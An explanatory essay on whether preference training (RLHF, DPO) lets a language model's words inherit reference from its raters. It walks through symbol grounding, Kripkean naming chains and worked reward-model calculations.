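# Can human feedback pass reference from raters to language models?

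## Borrowed meaning and how raters train a language model

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about. "Canberra" refers to a city and "uranium" to a metal, and most people who use these words have never visited the city or handled the metal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce such words. Their developers train them first on huge amounts of text and then on the judgements of raters, people who write, compare or score answers. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the words these models produce refer to anything or only resemble words that do.

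According to the inheritance reply, a language model's words can come to refer to things through its raters. Raters live among things such as cities and metals, and the words of their language already refer to those things. If raters' judgements shape a model, then on this view its words can borrow their meaning from the raters' words. This is a response to an older argument that a machine given only symbols can never get from them to the things they stand for.

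### Learning a language from a dictionary

The standard statement of the older argument is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, so the reader never learns what any of them means. He thought the task would be difficult, though perhaps not hopeless, for a person learning Chinese as a second language. People who decipher dead languages do something similar, using the language they already speak and their knowledge of the world. He thought the task was impossible for a learner with no first language, and that a computer program that handles symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position.

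Harnad granted that people may still be able to read the program's output. The symbols of a chess program or a theorem prover can be interpreted consistently throughout. But he held that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", just as it is with the marks in a book. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how a system's symbols could mean something without that dependence.

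Harnad's own solution was to connect words to the senses. To identify horses, a system needs detectors that extract, from the images horses cast on its retina, the features that separate them from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" can then name whatever the detector responds to, and the system can define further words by combining such names, in the form "an X is a Y that is Z". Harnad thought neural networks were a natural mechanism for the detectors. Modern language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text learns how words relate to other words without any sensory input to connect them to.

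*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the difficulty for language models. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These numbers are less arbitrary than the shapes of characters because they reflect how people use the words. But they reflect how words relate to other words, and it remains unclear how calculating with them could make a word refer to a horse.

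The best-known version of this worry is a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. It has never encountered a coconut or learned what the signal for one stands for. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked for something practical, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible replies to such questions, so they let the octopus succeed and suppose that the castaways may never notice. Its messages still seem to lack meaning of their own, which suggests that the intuition never depended on how fluent the octopus was. Better performance alone will not settle whether a model's words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière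 reject the intuition, for reasons to do with what training selects for.

Part of the trouble is the word "grounding", which researchers use for several relations. A word may have ties to sensory images, as Harnad wanted, or to other words, as "bachelor" has to "unmarried". Two speakers may ground a conversation by checking that they take a word the same way, and a program may ground its answers in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation to another and leave open how any representation reaches the world. Only what they call referential grounding does that: whatever it is that connects a representation to its referent. (They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in the inferences people draw with them.)

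Harnad could object that his sensory images already have a causal link to the horse. They do, but then the causal link explains why they refer to it, and the question is which causal links suffice. This matters for the inheritance reply because, if a camera is not enough by itself to secure reference, a system without one might still refer through a connection that runs through other people.

The dispute is also narrower than the one about whether machines think. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask only whether the words a model produces refer. They set aside whether the model itself uses those words to refer to anything, as a speaker does.

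### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers discuss borrowed meaning under the heading of intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define as aboutness. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose. A belief has intentionality because it can be about something, such as icebergs. Hopes, fears, sentences, maps and films have it too, but an iceberg does not.

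Many philosophers have held that sentences get their meaning from people. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use the marks to communicate those beliefs. The sentence has derived intentionality, which means that it is about something only because of what other minds mean by it or how they interpret it. The people have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else. John Searle is the best-known defender of this ordering. In his theory, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarises it, the meaning of language rests on the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind and brain. His case against computers starts from the premise that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor "by itself sufficient for" it (Searle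 2002). He concludes that running the right program cannot guarantee that anything in the machine has content.

Haugeland gives an example that is close to a chatbot. He starts with a printed encyclopedia, which has derived intentionality if anything does, and imagines putting its contents into a computer and turning its index into a system that answers typed questions. The system is still a tool, even if naive users might think they are talking with somebody, and its answers are about things because of how people use it.

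Dennett and Haugeland also discuss a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If someone ships it to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same weight, size and metal, it will accept those coins too. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. The owners' purposes determine what counts as an error, and if counterfeits became common the owners would refit the machine to reject them. Raters are in a similar position with a language model, since they too mark some outputs as errors and so cause changes in the mechanism. On the traditional view, this would give the model no more meaning of its own than the owners give the vending machine.

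Dennett and Haugeland report that view in order to dispute it. They think the most promising approach denies that even mental representations have original intentionality. If they are right, derived intentionality is no special defect of machines, because human thought has it too. The inheritance reply does not depend on whether they are right. It is compatible with people having original intentionality and models lacking it, as long as derived reference can still be genuine reference. Whether it can depends on what "derived" means, and the word is ambiguous.

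### Interpreter-dependent meaning and inherited reference

Suppose that ants crossing a patch of sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student named Luke texts the same words to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen, who adapt the case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, observe that a passer-by can read the trail as a sentence, but that its meaning comes from the reader. Luke's message means something whether or not anybody reads it. It makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the one substantial thing Luke believes about him is wrong.

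The trail has interpreter-dependent meaning because it is about Peano only while someone reads it that way. Luke's word has inherited reference. He got the name from other users, who got it from others before them, and it now refers when he uses it, whether or not anyone interprets him. Most reference is inherited like this. Few people could tell uranium from lead by looking, but a speaker who has met the word only in newspapers still says something about uranium when she calls it dangerous. In Putnam's example, which Mandelkern and Linzen repeat, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. That person has said something false, so "beech" must already have referred to beeches when they used it.

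Much of the literature on machines runs together two questions: whether a representation gets its content from other states that have content, and whether it needs a reader to have any content at all. Harnad denies that the symbols in a book have intrinsic meaning, because their meaning comes from people's heads. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "intrinsic" for meaning that does not depend on an interpreter. They hold that the words people utter have intrinsic meaning even though it comes from the speakers' beliefs and intentions. A letter, for example, gets its meaning from the person who wrote it and keeps that meaning while no one is reading it.

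The inheritance reply needs inherited reference, because interpreter-dependent meaning doesn't require raters. Any output that an English speaker can read already has interpreter-dependent meaning before a rater has seen the model, and so does the trail in the sand. If that were all the raters could supply, their work would make no difference to reference. The reply has to establish that feedback gives the model's words the same kind of reference as Luke's, so that "Canberra" in its output refers to the city even if nobody reads the output.

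Copying can't explain how reference would pass to a language model either. A photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano because Luke's message was. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière stress, language models mostly produce sentences that no one ever wrote or thought, so there is usually no author whose meaning the output could carry over. If reference passes to a model, it has to pass to the model's new combinations of words.

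What the recipient must contribute is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the meaning of a sound to the intentions of "a speaker or perhaps a community of speakers". If each speaker's own intentions must confer the meaning, a model needs intentions before it can inherit any, but if the community's practice is enough, the model may need only to take part in that practice in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards the community view, drawing on Saul Kripke's account of how names pass from speaker to speaker along communication chains, though they offer no decisive argument. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) disputes their approach.

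### How text and ratings shape a model

Training begins with a corpus, a collection of text that may include books, websites, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable in that context, and repeats the step. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about two trillion tokens in this way.

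This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text. If a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", the model may answer, or it may add more quiz questions, since quizzes are common in its corpus. Its words come from people, most of whom used them to refer to things. For example, residents, journalists and geography teachers wrote "Canberra" to refer to the city.

To turn the base model into an assistant, developers have raters write the replies that a good assistant would give to requests, which the raters either receive or invent. The developers then train the model on this text by predicting the next token, as they did with the base model. This is the same kind of training on human-written text, except that there is much less text and the raters wrote it for the model to imitate.

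In the next stage, the raters no longer supply the words. The model generates two or more answers to one request, and a rater marks the best one, usually following written guidelines about accuracy, helpfulness and harm. Choosing is faster than writing, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. The developers collect a large set of records, each holding a request, the competing answers and the rater's choice.

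Raters can't judge everything a model might say, so developers use records of raters' choices to train a reward model. This is typically a second language model, altered to return a single number for an answer instead of text. Training raises the number for answers that raters picked and lowers it for those they didn't pick. The reward model can then score answers no one has seen, and its scores serve as predictions of what a rater would choose.

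In the final adjustment, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to produce odd strings that score well but that nobody likes. Some developers omit the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the recorded choices, and some use another model in place of the rater. The term "preference training" covers all these methods of adjusting a model towards answers that raters, or the models replacing them, judged better, and each method's formula determines what a choice can change in the model.

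### Canberra and Sydney

In one of millions of such judgements, a rater might see the request "What is the capital of Australia?" and two answers from the model, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The rater picks the first. The choice is recorded, and it eventually makes the model somewhat more likely to name Canberra when asked the question.

The rater in this story has some contact with the world, though perhaps not much. She may have lived in Canberra, learned the fact at school, or looked it up, or she may have clicked at random. The record of her choice would be the same in every case. The model also generated both answers, and both city names were in its vocabulary before she chose between them.

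The inheritance reply must identify what could carry reference from a rater to the model when she provides only a preference between two strings. Her choice might make the model a further link in a communication chain. Or it might help give the model's internal states a selected function, a job they have because of the past successes that explain why training kept them.

It is also unclear whether raters pass on any reference that pretraining had not. If the base model's "Canberra" already referred to the city, because it came from the texts of people who knew Canberra, the rater may have improved the model's accuracy without changing what the word refers to. If it referred to nothing, a defender of the reply has to explain how a choice between two sentences gave the word a reference when trillions of tokens of human writing had not. Mandelkern and Linzen report that the philosopher Patrick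 Butlin defended a position of this second kind in 2021, arguing that chatbots' words can refer and that those of plain language models cannot.

Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the rater is one of them and picks the answer that says so, the model becomes more likely to say something false. Luke's message suggests that this is harmless to reference, because a false sentence about Sydney is still about Sydney. But in the vending machine example, the owners' verdicts settled what counted as an error. If raters' verdicts do the same for a model, a mistake that enough of them share might change what its words are about.

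## What a rating passes to the model

To prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a rater has to understand the question, recall or look up the capital, and see which answer matches it. The developers keep only what she types or clicks, which may be an answer in her own words, a choice between two answers, or a score. Each enters training through its own formula, which determines how much of what she meant can affect the model.

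### An answer in the rater's own words

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early, well-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write answers to roughly 13,000 requests, then trained their base model, GPT-3, to reproduce those answers.

Suppose one contractor wrote "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Training treats this sentence like any other text. At each position, it reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the contractor wrote. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 (treating the name as one token), the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. The update raises the score of "Canberra" and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the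 probability that token had. It makes similar corrections at "capital" and "Australia", so each word of the sentence has its own effect on the model.

The rater's words therefore reach the model in the order she wrote them, but her reasons for choosing them do not. The same is true of a geography teacher's web page in the pretraining corpus. The rater wrote to teach a model and the teacher did not, which may matter to a philosopher who thinks reference depends on intentions, but it does not affect the loss. If human text brings reference into a model, these answers do so in the same way as the corpus did, and if the corpus failed to, 13,000 more answers are unlikely to succeed.

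They are also a small addition to what the model has already read. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens for the main stage of pretraining and 37.5 billion, less than half of one per cent of that, for the final training on instructions and feedback. Raters also don't write all such text. In the model card for its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) describes question-and-answer pairs that its research team constructs or annotates "manually or automatically".

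### A choice between two answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to teach programs to play video games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A database stored each judgement as the two clips and a marker for the preferred one.

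The rater wrote none of the words in the record for the Canberra pair. She added only the same kind of marker. For InstructGPT, even the requests came mostly from OpenAI's customers.

To learn from such markers, developers commonly use a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A is the reward, the number that the reward model returns for answer A. The function σ turns any difference in rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

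The reward model's loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the rater made:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model initially gives both answers in the Canberra pair a reward of 0. It then predicts that the rater will choose Canberra with probability 0.5, and when she does, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls fastest when the reward for Canberra rises and the reward for Sydney falls by equal amounts. One full step changes each by 0.5, giving rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The predicted probability of her choice is now 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If a second rater makes the same choice, a full step changes each reward by only 0.27, because the model already gave that choice a higher probability. If the first rater had chosen Sydney, the rewards would have changed by the same amounts in the opposite directions.

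In practice the steps are much smaller, and they change the reward model's parameters, not the two rewards directly. This also changes other rewards, perhaps for other sentences that name Canberra or for other accurate answers about capitals. How far the effect spreads depends on what the reward model already treats as similar. InstructGPT's reward model began as a copy of the language model after it had been trained on the contractors' written answers, so the similarities came mostly from pretraining. The rater's choice is consistent with many preferences, such as for true answers, for answers that mention Canberra, or for the less famous city. Further choices rule some of these out, but only where the reward model can already distinguish between them.

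A choice also doesn't record whether either answer was good. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both of them changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that reward functions lead to the same predicted preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the request and not on the answer. If the model had offered Sydney and Melbourne, and the rater had picked Sydney as the more excusable mistake, the record would have had the same form as the one in which the winning answer was true.

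### From rewards to the model's words

The reward model then has to change the language model. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, and they look for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average, over the answers the policy itself writes:

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the request and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability given by the starting model, a copy saved before preference training began. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

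The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the starting model names Canberra 60 per cent of the time, names Sydney 30 per cent of the time, and gives some other answer the remaining 10 per cent. If β is 1, the two cities have the rewards from the worked step, and any other answer has a reward of 0, the probabilities change as follows.

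| Answer | Starting model | After a choice of Canberra | After a choice of Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 78% | 38% |
| Sydney | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| Anything else | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The multiplication limits how much raters' choices can change the model. An answer with zero probability under the starting model will still have zero afterwards, whatever its reward. Real models never assign exactly zero, but an answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion would need a reward about 28 points higher to become as likely as one that was nearly certain. Raters would almost never see such an unlikely answer, since they compare what the model writes. Developers can collect new comparisons on the latest version and repeat the process, and the model may change a lot over several rounds, but each round begins with words that the model already produces.

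Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, and it does without the reward model. They rearranged the exact solution so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy. Apart from a term that is the same for both answers and cancels, the reward of an answer is β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since training started. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

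loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost.

When DPO begins, the policy and the starting model are the same, so both logarithms are zero. The Canberra pair therefore starts with equal rewards and a loss of 0.69. The two answers share the words "The capital of Australia is", and the probabilities of those words cancel, leaving only the city name. The update raises the raw score of "Canberra" by β/2, lowers that of "Sydney" by β/2, and does not directly change the score of any other token. With β and the step size both at 1, a single update produces the table's third column exactly.

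The written answer trained the model to prefer each word in that answer over every other word in its vocabulary, while the comparison trained it only to prefer one name over another in one place. The comparison's advantage is that a rater choosing between two nearly identical answers can show exactly where the fault lies. If she had compared two long essays on Australia, her choice would have affected every word in which they differed, including those she thought fine.

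Rafailov and colleagues say such training is meant to select the responses people want from the wide range of things a model knows and can do. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want the model to know about it but not to repeat it in half of its answers. A base model is trained on text by many people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia and many who know it is Canberra. A rater's choice of "Canberra" makes the model answer as the second group would. The update doesn't require it to forget what the first group wrote or to use the word "Sydney" for anything else.

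Real training often combines ratings with learning directly from text. The final InstructGPT models kept training on ordinary pretraining text while the reward model scored their answers, because preference training alone had hurt performance on some standard tests. Before applying DPO, if the model that wrote the answers in a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train their starting model to reproduce the winning answers. The model learns from those answers as text, just as it would from a rater's own sentences.

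### A score

Raters can also mark a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had made something up. They used these marks to evaluate their models and used rankings for training. If developers trained on such marks, the reward model could learn to predict the mark for each answer, and the second stage would stay the same.

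Unlike a comparison, a score has a fixed scale, so a rater can give both the Sydney and Melbourne answers a 1 to record that both are wrong. But a 3 for a paragraph about Australia does not show whether the problem was the capital, the date of federation or the tone. Developers may discard more information when they combine several raters' judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters are for, distinguishes giving a reward model the majority's verdict from giving it the percentage of raters who said yes. The majority verdict contains less information, but Coyne thinks using it is sometimes appropriate, for instance when the disagreement is only noise.

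Comparisons also become scores once a reward model has learned from them, and in that kind of training the score is the only feedback the policy gets on an answer. One objection to the inheritance reply is therefore that only a number reaches the model. But training uses that number to change the probability of the words in the answer that was scored, and the number would have no effect without those words.

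### How much raters can tell a model

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the choice was predictable or if the rater sometimes clicks carelessly. So 50,000 comparisons carry at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, roughly the size of a thousand words of plain text. Ten million comparisons would carry at most 1.25 megabytes.

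Rankings carry somewhat more information. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons but carries only about 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. Ouyang and colleagues found the comparisons "very correlated", and their reward model overfitted when they treated each one as a separate example. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers without ties, the total would have been about 76 kilobytes.

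*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a pretraining corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that GPT-4's parameters have about 3 bits of storage for each token of training text. At that rate, V4-Pro's corpus would amount to about 99 trillion bits, roughly two billion times as much as the 50,000 comparisons. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting the argument.

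The reward model can score far more answers than the raters saw, but this doesn't raise the limit on how much information the raters supply. Its scores depend on their choices and on what it had already learned, mainly in pretraining. If the language model learns more than 50,000 bits from those scores, the excess did not come from the raters.

An experiment without human feedback suggests that a model may need to store little when it learns from rewards. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* considers a model that practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplies one bit, the model has 320,000 bits to absorb. The experimenters froze the model's original parameters and trained a small add-on with about 3 million parameters. It learned as well as a model in which every parameter could change. But the reward depended on whether the answer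 was correct, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about learning from raters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, proposes an explanation for how preference training can change a model's behaviour so much with so few bits. Every bit of reward concerns the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. A few bits can therefore change a strong base model a great deal, and the post reports strong gains after as few as ten training steps. On the same account, learning from rewards cannot teach a model a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. The post assumes that the reward captures exactly what the developers want, but raters' choices only approximate that.

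### What the limit rules out

Comparisons cannot teach a model both a vocabulary and what its words refer to. Suppose a model had a list of names and a list of a thousand things that each name might refer to. Matching one name to one thing would take about 10 bits, and a comparison gives at most one bit, so 50,000 comparisons could match at most about 5,000 names, even if none were used to teach grammar, facts or manners. The model would also need to have both lists already. Raters can, however, choose among the uses of words that the model learned in pretraining.

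The small number of bits that ratings carry doesn't show that raters cannot affect reference. Fixing what a single name refers to may take very little information. Picking out one person from the eight billion alive takes 33 bits, and choosing between two cities takes one. Luke's word referred to Peano even though Luke had almost no information about him, which counts against the assumption that reference requires a lot of information. A large amount of information doesn't guarantee reference either, if the common intuition about the octopus is right.

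A defender of the inheritance reply cannot rely only on the fact that naming takes little information, however. A registrar can record a child's name in a few letters because the parents are talking about that child and everyone concerned already knows how names work. The rater's one bit distinguishes two strings of text. It makes "Canberra" the better answer to a question, but does not connect "Canberra" to the city. Either the string had that connection before she saw it, or many such verdicts can create it because they depend on which city really is the capital.

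### Copying and setting a standard

These possibilities correspond to two ways in which people shape a model. In pretraining, and when raters write answers, the model learns to continue text as people would, and it gets "Canberra" by copying how they use it. When raters compare answers, they judge words the model has produced, and their verdict sets a standard that its use of "Canberra" has to meet. Similarly, a teacher can pass the word to a pupil by using it in class, or can mark an essay in which the pupil already uses it. The marks would not teach the pupil the word, but they could keep the pupil's use of it in line with the facts about the city.

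If reference comes through copying, training without raters does not make a model any less able to refer, and it matters little whether people or other AI models do the judging. If reference comes from the standard raters apply, they could supply something that text alone does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the standard such a role. They argue that training a model on norms such as factual accuracy can give its internal states functions that concern the world, though they think pretraining alone may sometimes be enough.

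On that second view, what the raters judge matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues told the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first, and asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to take priority only in the final evaluations. A rater who chose Canberra during training was most likely rewarding a true answer, since a false one is seldom much help, but truth was not her first criterion. The formulas don't specify how closely such a standard has to follow the facts before it could connect a word to a city.

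## The argument from chains of communication

Comparisons contain too little information to teach a model what each of its words stands for. This would defeat the inheritance reply if speakers needed that information to refer, but many philosophers think they don't. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as who used the word before her. If they are right, a model might get "Canberra" from people much as Luke got "Peano", while knowing almost nothing about the city. It would then matter which stage of training connects the model to those people.

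### How a name passes from speaker to speaker

On an older view, which philosophers associate with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a speaker attaches a description to a name, and the name refers to whoever fits it. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch gives a counterexample in the style of Saul Kripke. Martha has lived for years with an isolated people in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was born outside the United States. She can now ask who Obama is, or whether the story is true, and her questions are about Obama even though the only description she has doesn't fit him.

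Kripke proposed that a name's reference depends on the history of its use rather than on a description the speaker has in mind. In *Naming and Necessity*, he describes parents who name a baby, a step philosophers call baptism, and talk about the baby to their friends. The friends use the name with other people, and eventually someone overhears it. He gives the example of a man who knows that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist but couldn't explain his theories or tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. When this man uses the name, he refers to Feynman because the chain of uses that reached him began with Feynman.

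Kripke thought that someone who hears a name joins the chain only if he intends, when he learns it, to use it for whatever the person he heard it from used it for. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would make a nice name for his pet aardvark, he is using the same sound but not referring to Napoleon. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they meet this condition.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ, which ordinarily looks and behaves like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on both planets used the word "water" and had the same beliefs about the liquid. Yet people on Earth were talking about H₂O and their twins about XYZ, because each community had learned to use the word for a different liquid. Putnam also argued that communities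 divide linguistic labour, so a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms by relying on experts who can tell them apart.

Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. A man with arthritis comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, since arthritis affects only the joints, but it is still a belief about arthritis. Doctors in his community settle what the word covers, and he would accept their correction. Burge argued that if those doctors had also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, the same man with the same aches would have believed something different.

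Kripke's chain runs back through earlier speakers, whereas Putnam and Burge hold that speakers also depend on living experts. A speaker who depends on experts has to be open to correction by them. Raters could have a role here, since their work is close to correcting a model's answers.

### Pretraining as a link

Mandelkern and Linzen think the symbol grounding argument is wrong about the symbols in a corpus. People used those words to refer to things, and each word has a history that leads back to its referent. Luke refers to Peano without access to the history of the name, so a model should not need that access either. The model does need to belong to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, as Luke does and the ants do not.

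As a reason to count a language model as a member of the speech community, Mandelkern and Linzen point out that current models converse in ordinary ways. They then consider whether a member must also draw some of the inferences that others draw, such as that an elm is a tree. Models should be able to do this, because they learn relations between words from text.

To argue that a member of a speech community does not need sensory contact with the world, they describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes by thought. He learns to hold fairly normal conversations. They presume most people would say that Izzy had joined the speech community and that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. But Izzy is a human being with wishes of his own, and one of his messages asks someone to get him out. The case is therefore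 good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but not that something without wishes or intentions could refer.

Koch assumes that models have no mental states and so cannot meet Kripke's condition as it stands, and he asks what the condition is for. He argues that once a speaker has learned a name, it keeps its referent unless she decides to use it differently. People say "Obama" automatically and don't renew an intention to conform each time. When a speaker first picks up a name, however, something has to make her future use continuous with other people's past use. An intention does this in people, and Koch thinks the design does it in a model, because pretraining adjusts the model to use words as they are used in its corpus. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch proposes that engineers can exclude them by building a system in which they don't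 occur. He calls this a "reference-sustaining training mechanism".

Koch extends the argument to paradigm terms, words that apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. Kripke suggested that "gold", for example, names the substance that almost all of some initial set of items are made of. Words for chemical and biological kinds are paradigm terms, and on the view Koch favours, so are social terms such as "money" and "point guard". Speakers pass these terms on as they pass on names, so a model could acquire them in the same way.

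The argument also works with some modified versions of Kripke's account. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it, so a name's referent can change when that source changes. By information Evans meant beliefs and similar mental states. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to these states is its statistical data about the words that occur around the name. Those data come from what people wrote about the referent.

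A corpus contains many chains, though, and some share a name. If somebody did call an aardvark Napoleon and wrote a blog about it, the model would learn that use along with the historians'. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that this could make the reference of its words less determinate. They reply that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

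### Water and oxygen

Ostertag denies that the history of a word settles what it refers to. He begins with the claim that to explain why one thing is so and not another, we have to cite a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan do not. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has the disease and they don't, as long as neither of them had it too.

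On Earth, "water" refers to H₂O and not to Twin Earth's XYZ because only H₂O has played a part in the history of the word. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every river and glass of water in it also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could supply the missing difference. Ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and the purity they expect in the laboratory depends on the experiment. Ordinary speakers would therefore have to defer to the right uses among chemists, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the kinds of beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen had called unnecessary.

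This objection bears more on how a word first gets its referent than on how later speakers acquire it, and Koch treats these as separate questions. Suppose that something besides history, perhaps the interests of early speakers, made "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen. A child who learns the word today does not have to fix its referent again. The same could be true of a model, if it has really joined the chain.

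Ostertag doubts that language models' words refer. He points out that Kripke was careful not to describe the links in a chain of communication as mere causes, and that each link depends on a speaker's intention to preserve the reference. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

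### The missing intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their case on the claim that meaning requires intentions. Suppose that Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what Sita meant determines what her word refers to, even against the obvious interpretation. They also discuss "boot", which means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. They argue that only the speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is using. Both uses have a long history, so history alone cannot determine which one is hers.

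They do not require speakers to reflect on their intentions. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her belief about a flying mammal leads her to say the sentence. They argue that a model has nothing comparable because it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers encode words. It also assigns "bat" the same vector whichever sense the writer had in mind.

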